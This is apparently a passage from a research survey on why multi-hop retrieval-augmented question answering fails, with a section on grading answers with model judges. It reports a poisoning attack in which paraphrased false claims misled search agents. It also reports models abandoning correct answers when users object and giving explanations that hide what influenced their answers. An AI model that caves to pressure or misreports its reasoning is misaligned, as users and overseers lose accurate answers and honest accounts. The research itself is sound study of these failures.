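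Repeating a false claim can make it more persuasive, partly because the copies keep better evidence out of the input. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a document collection that still contained the original source. This overturned 58–73% of the answers that various search agents had previously got right. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents usually stopped before finding the original. Three agents studied in more detail adopted the false claim in 70–85% of cases when they missed the source and 25–34% when they found it. When the source was in the input, eight copies were hardly more persuasive than one.

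## The reasoning chain as the cause: supported steps, wrong conclusion

A model can find the right sentences, follow them instead of its memory, and still make a mistake in its reasoning. The passages may support every step of a chain that doesn't answer the question, or one early step may be wrong and the rest of the chain may build on it. The evidence for these two problems is different, though people often treat them as the same.

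### Sound steps that miss the question

Chu and colleagues turn their two tests, local soundness and global sufficiency, into three marks for each response, each of which is either 1 or 0:

- *L*, for local soundness, is 1 if every substantive step has support. A step is substantive if deleting it would remove a fact, an inference or a calculation, so restating the question doesn't count.
- *A*, for alignment, is 1 if the trace pursues what the question asks for, including the right person or thing, the right relation and the right type of answer.
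- *C*, for closure, is 1 if the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer.

Global sufficiency requires both alignment and closure, so

G = A × C

A response falls into what they call the local-global gap when L = 1 and G = 0. That can happen in three ways, illustrated here with the invented question about the city where the Varnholm Library's architect died:

| Failure | What the trace contains | Submitted answer |
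|---|---|---|
| Path deviation: the trace pursues the wrong target | Lindqvist designed the library. She ran a practice in Oslo. | Oslo |
| Incomplete reasoning: the trace has the right target but stops short | Lindqvist designed the library. | Oslo |
| Answer decoupling: the trace establishes the right answer and the model submits another | Lindqvist designed the library. She died in Gothenburg. | Bergen |

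A path deviation can be very slight. In a training example that Chu and colleagues constructed, a novel's author, Ada, was born in Paris, France. If the question is which country she was born in, the trace should end with France. A trace that ends with Paris gives the city instead, but it uses the same two facts and says nothing false about Ada, so checking each claim against the passages would not reveal the mistake.

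### How often it happens

The models in the study were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B. Each answered the 866 questions that had passed the human screening, writing numbered steps and then a final answer. The researchers switched off the mode in which the Qwen models reason at length before answering.

Two people labelled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before they saw the submitted answer, and the closure before they saw the reference answer. This kept a wrong answer from prompting them to look for a bad step. Another person settled their disagreements, which arose in nearly a third of the responses and were mostly about whether a step had support. Clear definitions seem to matter a lot for such judgements. Yadav and colleagues, who also had people classify errors in multi-hop reasoning, found that agreement rose as they replaced loose categories with formal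 ones.

Of the 2,598 responses, 81.4% had the right answer, 79.3% were locally sound and 88.0% were globally sufficient, but only 73.7% were both locally sound and globally sufficient. Of the 313 responses that were not globally sufficient, 145 were locally sound, so nearly half of these failures would pass a perfect check of the individual steps. Those 145 were made up of 51 path deviations, 25 cases of incomplete reasoning and 69 cases of answer decoupling.

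The gap explains a smaller share of the wrong answers. It covers 132 of the 484, and the published counts allow a further split:

| Trace behind the wrong answer | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unsupported step | 352 | 73% |
| Only supported steps, which establish the right answer | 69 | 14% |
| Only supported steps, but the wrong target or an unfinished chain | 63 | 13% |

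So in these models, about one error in eight comes from a chain of supported steps that reaches a wrong conclusion. Most errors involve an unsupported step, though the trace may also have other faults.

The annotators also recorded what was wrong with each of the 936 unsupported steps. In 391, the model stated a fact that the passages didn't support. In another 249, it misjudged what the passages contained, for example by claiming that they lacked information they gave. A further 196 were invalid inferences, such as treating two people as one, and the remaining 100 were errors in comparing, calculating or applying a condition. Only the last two groups, about a third of the total, are clearly reasoning errors. The 249 misjudgements look more like the reading failures that other researchers describe, and some of the 391 unsupported facts may have come from parametric memory.

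These labels describe what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they arrived at their answers. A flaw in the written trace therefore doesn't prove that it caused the error. To test that, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the answer changed too.

### An early mistake that later steps inherit

Ling and colleagues illustrate the other kind of failure with a hypothetical example, the question "Which university did the author of *The Hobbit* attend?" The system first looks up who wrote *The Hobbit*. It retrieves a page about Peter Jackson, who directed the films, and records him as the author instead of J. R. R. Tolkien. It then looks up which university Jackson attended, finds a biography of him, and answers with whatever institution appears in it.

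Once the system has recorded Jackson's name, the second question follows from that answer, and the biography may well support the second answer. A checker that looked only at the second hop could approve it. But the first hop is false, because no passage identifies Jackson as the book's author. By the definitions of Chu and colleagues, the chain is locally unsound, so it falls outside the local-global gap. A careful check of the first hop would catch this mistake, but checking single steps against the passages would not catch the error in the trace that ends in Paris.

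Ling and colleagues also measured how often a model's reasoning steps drift from the question. They had GPT-3.5-turbo reason step by step on MuSiQue questions, then used GPT-4o to compare each step with the dataset's own breakdown of the question. The share of steps that departed from the breakdown rose from 6.7% on two-hop questions to 16.4% on three-hop and 29.2% on four-hop questions. Ling and colleagues attribute the rise to "attention decay", meaning that the model loses track of the main question as the chain grows.

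The rise may be partly an artefact, because a long question can often be broken down in several valid ways and the comparison penalises any that differs from the official one. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model. A second measure, the share of hops at which the retrieved evidence didn't mention the person or thing the step asked about, rose much less steadily. It was 21.4% for two-hop questions, 17.4% for three-hop questions and 25.9% for four-hop questions. Some of those cases are probably search failures.

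### Facts that a model has but doesn't join

The idea that models have trouble combining facts predates most of this work. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often failed the full question even when they could answer each half separately, which the researchers called the compositionality gap.

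*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples on which a model gets both steps right but fails the combined task. For instance, a model might name a book's author and give that author's birth year, but fail to give the year when it is given only the book's title. The study found the gap in newer models too, including ones from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. It also tested tasks other than factual recall, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

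Neither study supplied passages, so they are only indirect evidence about RAG. The newer one also had models complete a pair directly, with no steps in between. That turns out to matter. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, built questions with invented names and hid the needed facts among very similar ones. They then varied the number of hops and the length of the text. These are average token F1 scores for Qwen3-14B, with 300 questions behind each figure:

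| Text length and method | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, direct answer | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 500 tokens, written steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 tokens, direct answer | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 tokens, written steps | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

In short texts, the model could find single facts perfectly but often couldn't combine them without writing out the steps. Writing them out almost eliminated the problem. In that sense, the gap that Press and colleagues described has largely closed for models that reason in writing over a short text. In long texts, written steps helped with two-hop questions but weren't enough for four-hop questions.

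### How errors add up

The usual explanation for the decline is that small errors multiply. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1) × P(step 3 right, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If each factor is 0.95, a four-step chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and a ten-step chain with probability of about 0.60. The product is always valid, but using a model's measured accuracy on single steps for every factor assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, meaning that an error at one step is no more or less likely on questions where another step goes wrong.

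How often every step in a chain is right depends heavily on whether the steps fail on the same questions. Suppose that each of four steps is right on 95% of questions. If their errors always fall on the same questions, all four steps are right on 95% of them. If the errors are independent, that drops to 81%, which is close to the worst case of 80%, where the errors always fall on different questions.

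The labels from Chu and colleagues suggest that errors cluster within traces. Their annotators found 936 unsupported steps among about 12,100, or 7.7%, and traces averaged between four and five substantive steps. If errors were independent, about 69% of traces would have had no unsupported steps, but 79.3% had none. Some of the clustering reflects hard questions. When GPT-5.6 Sol applied the same guidelines, it rated 95.7% of Qwen3-8B's traces on 2WikiMultiHopQA as locally sound, but 43.1% of those on MuSiQue.

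Accuracy on longer chains is also higher than the simple formula predicts. Given only the needed paragraphs from a novel, the seven models that Gupta and colleagues tested averaged 94.2% on one-hop questions and 93.2% on four-hop questions. Raising the one-hop rate to the fourth power would predict 79% on the four-hop questions. When the models were given 128,000 tokens of the novel, the same calculation predicts 45%, but they scored 69%.

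That may be due to the questions as much as the models. One four-hop question mentions a cracked mirror, a power surge, a flickering control panel and rising temperatures, then asks which four malfunctions the team recorded. The reference answer lists the first three and an overheating coil. A model that gave only the first three was marked wrong, and Gupta and colleagues present this as a failure to combine evidence. But the question itself supplies most of the answer, and answering it doesn't require using one fact to find the next. The filtering also looks incomplete. It was meant to remove every question that any model missed, but it removed only 37 to 42 per thousand, while the weakest model alone missed about 90 to 100.

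In the long texts of Wan and colleagues, one-hop scores instead overpredict four-hop scores. Qwen3-14B scored an F1 of 0.96 on one-hop questions with written steps. If F1 is treated as a success rate, that predicts about 0.85 for four hops, but the model scored 0.09. The individual steps must have become much harder when they were part of a chain. One likely reason is that a one-hop question names the thing to look for, while in a longer chain the model must first identify it among many similar names. The four-hop texts also presented the facts out of order, with the second fact first and the first fact last.

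The product explains why long chains are fragile, but a model's accuracy on single facts poorly predicts how fragile they are. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a model may notice a mistake and go back, or reach the right answer despite it.

### A proposed limit on answering in one pass

Wan and colleagues argue that models fail on long multi-hop questions both because errors multiply and because the questions exceed a hard limit on what a model can do in a single response.

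The argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. They define a question's information demand as the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the passages are known. The model's output capacity is the entropy of the text it writes. The output can't carry more information about the answer than its own entropy, and a result called Fano's inequality states that anyone left with too much uncertainty must sometimes guess wrongly. Together these give

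h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log(N − 1) ≥ demand − capacity

Here Acc is accuracy, N is the number of possible answers, and h(Acc) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Acc, which is never more than one bit. If all the answers are equally likely, this simplifies to

Acc ≤ (capacity + 1) / demand

whenever the demand is greater than the capacity plus one. With a capacity of 200 bits, perfect accuracy is possible up to a demand of 201 bits. At 402 bits, accuracy can't exceed 50%. Wan and colleagues call the sudden change an "accuracy cliff".

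The mathematics is sound, but it's doubtful that it applies here. If the passages settle the answer, no uncertainty remains given the question and the passages, so the demand is zero and the bound allows perfect accuracy. Such a question is hard because the model has to find and join the facts, and entropy doesn't measure that work. The numbers are also implausible for short answers. Picking one name out of a million takes about 20 bits, and the name itself carries that much information.

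To connect the bound with their experiments, Wan and colleagues assume that demand grows in proportion to the length of the text and exponentially with the number of hops. They then choose the four numbers, including the capacity, that best fit the curve to each method's scores. The curves fit well, but with four adjustable numbers for 24 average scores, this is weak evidence that a shortage of capacity is the cause.

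The practical remedy, a system called InfoQA, works better than the theory behind it. InfoQA asks the model for one hop at a time, discards the reasoning and writes the result into the question. After finding that Frank Herbert wrote *Dune*, for example, it replaces "the person who wrote 'Dune'" with his name. Across two to four hops and all text lengths, it averaged 0.86, compared with 0.73 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On four-hop questions in texts of 4,000 tokens, it scored 0.93 against 0.49. When the researchers kept the old reasoning in the input, InfoQA's overall average fell to 0.78, so leftover text from earlier steps seems to be part of the problem.

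InfoQA still scored 0.30 on four hops at 10,000 tokens. Many of its remaining errors came from the rewriting, which sometimes dropped a condition such as a date. The model then followed a plausible chain but answered a slightly different question, another case of path deviation.

### Right answers from faulty chains

A model can also answer correctly when its reasoning chain fails. Researchers have known since at least 2019 that models can get multi-hop questions right by taking shortcuts that skip a hop. That year, Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal tested for this by adding misleading documents to the input. A model that matches the question to a single sentence may be misled by a similar one, while a model that follows each hop can rule it out.

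Ling and colleagues ran a test of this kind on HotpotQA questions. BiDAF, an older reader, lost 19.5% of its exact-match score on two-hop questions and 30.4% on three-hop ones. ReAgent, a newer system in which several agents check each other's work, lost 13.2% and 18.6%. Their own system, which checks every hop and can revise its plan, lost 12.7% and 9.3%. Not all of these losses are evidence of shortcuts, because a misleading document can also cause a model that was following the links properly to answer wrongly.

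Chu and colleagues found 28 right answers with globally insufficient traces. In 13 of those traces, every step had support. For example, a trace might establish only that Lindqvist designed the library, and the model might then answer "Gothenburg" because it was one of the few cities in the passages.

Unsupported steps were more common than shortcuts in the traces behind right answers. At least 200 of the 2,114 right answers, or nearly one in ten, had a flawed trace, and in most of these the flaw was an unsupported step that didn't lead to a wrong answer. For example, a model could write that the library opened in 1941 when the passage gives 1931, and still name the right city. The 28 cases are probably an undercount of shortcuts, since a model can guess an answer and write a complete and accurate trace for it.

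## The final step as the cause: answers that contradict the reasoning

A model can also finish a sound chain of reasoning and then submit an answer that contradicts it. Chu and colleagues give an example from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The question is which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly found in the passages that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck* and that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*. It then wrote that Jewison was born before Holofcener, but submitted *Please Give* as its answer.

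This is a case of what they call answer decoupling. Neither better passages nor more reasoning about the dates would have helped. But the last step in the trace names the director, so the model still had one small step left, from Jewison back to his film. Some cases of decoupling may therefore be ordinary reasoning errors in a final step that the model never wrote down.

Answer decoupling accounted for 69 of the 145 responses in the local-global gap. In another 18 responses, the trace contained an unsupported step but still established the right answer, and the model submitted a different one. Together, these 87 cases make up most of the 123 in which a trace on the right subject failed to establish the submitted answer. The 87 are 3% of all 2,598 responses and 18% of the wrong ones.

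Stronger models probably contradict their own reasoning less often, at least on easier questions. The six models that Yadav and colleagues studied, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, answered nearly every 2WikiMultiHopQA question correctly, so they could rarely have contradicted correct reasoning there.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer under pressure

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found the same kind of mismatch in conversations where a user keeps objecting. Their models had no retrieved passages, so the study shows that a correct reasoning trace can come with a wrong answer, but not how often this happens in RAG.

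In one experiment, a model answered each question once and then received eight objections to its answer. These included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer, but never new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C for a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", it went through the options again and concluded C in its reasoning trace, but it told the user D.

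For each question, they looked at the first round in which a right answer turned wrong, and had a language model read the trace to see which answer it reached. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on and off:

| Questions | Reasoning mode | First flips to a wrong answer | Trace still reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency (general knowledge) | On | 67 | 34 (51%) |
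| MT-Consistency | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | On | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch, but the counts support a milder reading. Turning reasoning on raised the percentage of flips that had a correct trace mostly by preventing other flips. On MT-Consistency, flips without a correct trace fell from 156 to 33, while flips with one rose only from 23 to 34. On MMLU-Pro, flips without a correct trace fell from 70 to 20, and flips with one rose from 12 to 20.

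The rate was lower on school maths problems, at 32% of 25 flips. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the answer to such a problem is the last step of the calculation, so the two are less likely to differ. The *Moonstruck* example fits this explanation, since its last step named a director but the question asked for a film.

They also added the opening words of an answer straight after Qwen3-32B's trace and measured the probability of each letter. In the mismatched cases, where the model's actual reply had given a wrong letter, the correct letter was the most likely one 84% of the time, and its average probability was 82%. The figure was 86% when they used the model's own opening words.

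The problem occurred mostly in rounds where the user suggested a wrong letter, so they suspect that the suggestion sways the output at the final step. Chance may also play a part. If software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, it will still pick something other than a letter with a probability of 82% nearly one time in five.

Having the model rewrite its answer to match its trace lowered accuracy. On MT-Consistency, the rewriting corrected 13% of the answers it affected and spoiled 56%, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and spoiled 35%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Li and colleagues explain that after the user objects repeatedly, the trace mentions both the right option and the user's wrong one, and the rewritten answer can match either. The spoiled answers were right before the rewriting, so in many of these mismatches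 the fault was probably in the trace.

In an ordinary RAG system, no user is insisting on a wrong answer. A passage that names a plausible wrong answer might have a similar effect, but this study doesn't test that.

### Mismatch across languages

Mismatches also occur when nobody objects. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions about history, politics and world facts in six languages, again without passages. They translated the responses into English, removed the final answer, and had a Llama model infer which option the remaining reasoning supported. The table shows the percentage of responses in which that option differed from the submitted answer, as a range across the six models.

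| Language | All answers | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1 | 0.6–2.0 | 3.4–12.9 |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2 | 0.7–2.4 | 8.1–17.1 |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9 | 0.7–1.9 | 9.0–20.6 |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1 | 0.9–2.1 | 13.3–21.8 |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0 | 1.0–2.7 | 11.6–27.0 |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3 | 6.3–8.9 | 18.0–28.1 |

The English rates are close to the 3% rate of answer decoupling in the study with passages, although the two measures differ. Mismatch was much more common among wrong answers, as expected if mismatch causes errors. But the Llama model was also given the question, and if it could produce the right answer on its own, it may have attributed that answer to an unclear trace. This would inflate the mismatch rate for wrong answers.

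Among right answers, mismatch was about as rare in Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian as in English, but several times more common in Korean, although the models were generally at least as accurate in Korean as in Hindi. Something specific to Korean, such as the translation, may be responsible. The reported translation check covered only 30 examples, all in Spanish. On a sample of 24 traces, the Llama model chose the same option as people only 62.5% of the time, so differences of a few points between languages are uncertain.

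### What might come between the trace and the answer

The model may answer with a name or number that appears in the trace but isn't its conclusion. *Please Give* is the last film title in the *Moonstruck* trace. It is also the first one in the question, so copying from either place would produce the same error.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether models copy a stated answer by giving them finished solutions to school maths problems. When the steps were right but the last line stated a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B gave the wrong answer 65% of the time. When the steps were wrong but the last line was right, it answered correctly 98.7% of the time. Larger models followed the wrong line less often, with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 doing so 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 1%.

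Small models thus seem to take their answer from whichever line looks like an answer. A multi-hop trace can contain several such lines, because each hop has its own answer. But these models were reading solutions supplied to them and may treat their own reasoning differently.

A wrong name alone does not show that a model copied it. Gupta and colleagues describe a model that named Sir Percival instead of Sir Galahad as the knight who secured a bridge. Readers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model mixed up the knights while reading or found Galahad and then wrote Percival.

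Requiring a particular output format could also make answers less accurate. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), six open-weight models answered maths, science and logic questions in formats such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. The instruction to use a format lowered their average accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points compared with free text. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy.

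*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a very different result for the same Claude model, whose accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. This is probably because the required layout was long, with separate fields for the known values, the approach, the checked steps and more, and many responses reached the length limit. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when none of its responses were cut off, so the limit doesn't explain everything. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

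In both studies, letting the models reason freely first and format the result afterwards recovered most of the loss. This suggests that the formats mainly damaged the reasoning, rather than making the models give answers that contradicted good reasoning. The most extreme case, in which Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only by filling in a function call, also fits this explanation. The model wrote no visible reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The short answer line that RAG experiments usually require restricts the model much less.

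In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had models count long rows of identical symbols, changing only whether the total was to be written in digits, words or spaced digits. In the seven set-ups that followed these instructions, changing the format did not consistently raise or lower the length at which the models lost count. Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a total exactly 100 too low, whichever format it used, so that error probably arose before it wrote the final answer.

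Some models write their reasoning in a separate block before the reply that the user sees, and this may also be a cause. Li and colleagues argue that the separation lets the reply differ from the reasoning. In tiny samples from MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, which has such a block, had a correct trace in 9 of its 17 first flips. Gemma-4-31B, which they ran without one, had a correct trace in 2 of 9.

The results from Ovalle and colleagues suggest the opposite. In their tests, Qwen3-32B, the main model in the study of user objections, had fewer mismatches with its reasoning mode on than off in five of the six languages. In English, the rate was 0.9% with reasoning and 2.2% without. The *Moonstruck* answer also came from a model with its reasoning mode off. So mismatches can occur without a separate reasoning block, and the block may matter only when something else in the conversation favours a wrong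 answer.

The model may also settle on an answer before it writes the trace. If it was already likely to answer *Please Give*, it could have stated the facts correctly and still given that answer.

### Traces that agree with the answer but did not produce it

An answer fixed before the reasoning starts can still agree with the trace. Suppose a model learned in training that the architect Marta Lindqvist died in Gothenburg. It could write a perfect trace from the invented passages about the Varnholm Library and answer "Gothenburg", but it would have given the same answer without them. A reader can see a contradiction, but couldn't tell from the text that the passages made no difference to the answer.

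In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by cutting the trace short or editing it and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing or altered steps. Researchers still use versions of these tests.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But these figures include multiple-choice questions and tasks where the model only had to pick a tool, so a first guess could easily be right.

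In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answer usually became stable in one sudden step, well before its reasoning ended. A Gemma 4 model typically reached that point 13–23% of the way through its reasoning trace, and gpt-oss-20b 43–68% of the way through. The study left out questions that the model could already answer correctly without a reasoning trace.

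They then altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on olympiad-level maths problems. The model still gave its original answer 61% of the time when the altered numbers came before that point, and 95% of the time when they came after it. The early steps clearly mattered, though the comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. When they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed the later steps, where the model might have caught the mistakes.

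How much of a reasoning trace matters seems to depend on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read two large models' final answers from their internal activity very early in the trace when the questions were easy recall, but they found genuine reasoning on hard, multi-step science questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar split, in which cutting the late steps did no harm on tasks with simple answers but removed useful computation on others.

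Editing tests can also mislead when the edited text includes the stated answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the maths solutions, which included the line stating the answer, the accuracy of a small Qwen2.5 model fell from 97% to 21%. With that line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Some earlier editing tests may therefore have measured where the answer was written rather than which steps the model needed.

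*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning traces and found that this changed their answers, so a trace can influence the answer that follows it. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the inserted text in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

A correct solution in the trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), researchers inserted complete correct solutions, and the models often failed to adopt them. One model took nearly 3,000 tokens to tentatively accept the right answer. Models can also answer correctly after a corrupted trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models doing this even when researchers had removed the question so that they couldn't start again.

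Few of these tests involve passages, but Chu and colleagues ran one that does. They kept the question and passages fixed, swapped the reasoning trace for one leading to a different answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers. Before any extra training, their three models favoured the answer that matched the trace for both the original and altered traces in about 75% of the pairs. In the other pairs, the preferred answer did not match the trace in at least one version. The altered traces contradicted the passages, so a model that kept to the original answer was sometimes right.

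## Whether a language model can judge the answers

Every estimate of how often models misread a passage or reason badly depends on how the answers are graded. Because exact match is often too strict, researchers increasingly use a model judge, a second language model that grades the answers. Like string-matching rules, a judge can be too strict or too lenient.

### What the judge receives and returns

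The judge's prompt usually contains the question, the reference answer, the answer to be graded (the candidate) and a rubric (a set of grading rules), and the judge returns a verdict. For the invented question about where the Varnholm Library's architect died, the reference is "Gothenburg" and a candidate might be "She died in Göteborg". A judge should accept this if it can match the city's Swedish name to its English one.

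Comparing two answers is easier than answering the question. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) instructs the judge to decide only whether the candidate matches the reference, not whether it thinks the candidate is correct. The judge therefore repeats any mistake in the reference.

The verdicts a judge can give vary between papers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has a separate grade for responses that don't attempt an answer, so refusals don't count as errors. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), the judge can also return "uncertain", which is scored as "wrong".

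Rubrics also differ, sometimes enough to change whether an answer is marked correct. The rubric for science problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) accepts 6.69 when the reference answer is 6.7, but a stricter rubric would reject it.

### Rules for calling two answers the same

Quiz competitions have had to settle such cases for decades, and Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, adapted their rules for grading models:

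- **Aliases:** accept widely recognised other names.
- **Dates and numbers:** require exact values unless the question asks for an approximation.
- **Less detail:** accept a less detailed answer if it keeps the essential information that the question asks for.
- **More detail:** accept additional information that doesn't contradict the question or the reference.
- **Meaning:** require the same meaning in context, however many words the two answers share.
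- **Irrelevant additions:** reject irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions.
- **Other possible answers:** accept a correct answer that is missing from the reference list.

The last rule asks for more than a comparison, since the judge has to know or find out whether the unlisted answer is true.

Reasonable graders can still disagree when they apply these rules. The verdicts in this table come from *PEDANTS*:

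| Question | Reference | Candidate | Verdict | Argument for the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Joe Biden become president? | Jan 20, 2021 | 2021 | Wrong, because dates must be exact | The year is right, only less detailed |
| What flattens Aron's hand and wrist? | A boulder | A rock | Wrong, because a rock can be any size | A boulder is a rock, and the question doesn't ask about size |
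| Which fibre-optic instrument might a surgeon use to look inside you? | Laparoscope | Endoscope | Right, because the term covers instruments for various parts of the body | "Endoscope" is the broader term, just as "rock" is |

Kamalloo and colleagues would probably have accepted "2021", since they accepted a year alone for a similar question. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the rules, accepts "1945" when the reference is "Sep 2, 1945", but that question asks what year the war ended. A question that begins with "when" doesn't specify how detailed the answer must be.

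The other two rows are harder to reconcile because both candidates are broader terms than the reference, yet one is wrong and the other right. The endoscope answer came from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which first ruled it incorrect and later reversed itself. The rules require an answer to keep the essential information, but graders have to decide for themselves what is essential.

Even with the grading rules in front of them, two people disagreed on 801 of 6,626 answers (12.1%), and no judge can agree with both of them on those 801. All 6,626 answers had failed exact match, so they were harder to grade than average.

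### How often judges agree with people

Recent studies mostly find that a language model judge and a person give the same verdict on about nine answers in ten. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Return or Revise?* on short answers to factual questions. A model first answered from memory and then revised its answer using retrieved passages. An outside annotator graded 480 pairs of these answers and agreed with the judge on 93.2% of the first drafts and 91.6% of the revisions.

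A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), it agreed with human annotators on 90.1–93.4% of responses from four leading models. It was also one of the four models, and it agreed with the annotators on 92.6% of its own responses, close to the average.

Some studies report higher figures under easier conditions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found 98–100% agreement, but with a single annotator. *Candidate supply and answer selection* reports agreement on 120 of 124 answers, after the human reviewer set aside three as too ambiguous to label. Leaving out ambiguous answers removes some of the cases where a model is most likely to disagree with a person.

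Agreement between a model and human graders can also be much worse. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a small model's answers to students' questions about policy, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its correctness scores averaged 1.44, while the human graders' averaged 1.24, and the two sets of scores agreed only slightly better than chance.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

If most answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

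kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at random but kept their own overall rate of "correct" verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, published the numbers needed for a worked example:

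| | Person: correct | Person: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The observed agreement is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%. By chance, both would say "correct" for 0.621 × 0.720 of the answers and "wrong" for 0.379 × 0.280, which adds up to 0.553. So

kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

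A judge that accepted every answer would agree with people 72% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

In nearly all the disagreements in the table, the judge rejects an answer that people accept, often because it is true but not specific enough. Neither summary figure shows this pattern. A researcher who relied on this judge would report an error rate of 37.9%, when people found 28.0%, and more than a quarter of the reported errors would be correct answers.

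Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. If both graders accept half the answers, 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84. If both accept 95%, the same 92% gives only 0.16, because chance agreement is 90.5%. Studies should therefore publish the full table of the two graders' verdicts.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges. On the MT-Bench benchmark, raw agreement was 33.8–41.3 percentage points higher than kappa (multiplied by 100). The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

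MT-Bench tests preferences, though. The judge picks the better of two responses or calls a tie, with no reference answer to check them against. The gap averaged 23.7 points on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, and 10.2 points on a third benchmark.

Chance alone doesn't seem to explain the MT-Bench gap either. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one third, so 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. But their raw agreement figure excludes the pairs that people called ties. If kappa includes those pairs, as it appears to, much of the gap comes from computing the two figures on different sets of pairs.

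Raw agreement overstates the reliability of judges that compare short answers with a reference, but by much less than it does on MT-Bench. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues report kappas of 0.86 and 0.83, 7 to 9 points below the raw agreement. The gap was 6 to 9 points in *Blind Men and the Elephant* and 14 points in the legal study.

A fairer standard is how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators each graded the same 1,994 answers, most of them from RAG systems. The questions came from sources that included SQuAD and HotpotQA. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.80. The best of 54 model judges reached 0.81 with the annotators, so on these answers they were about as good as another person.

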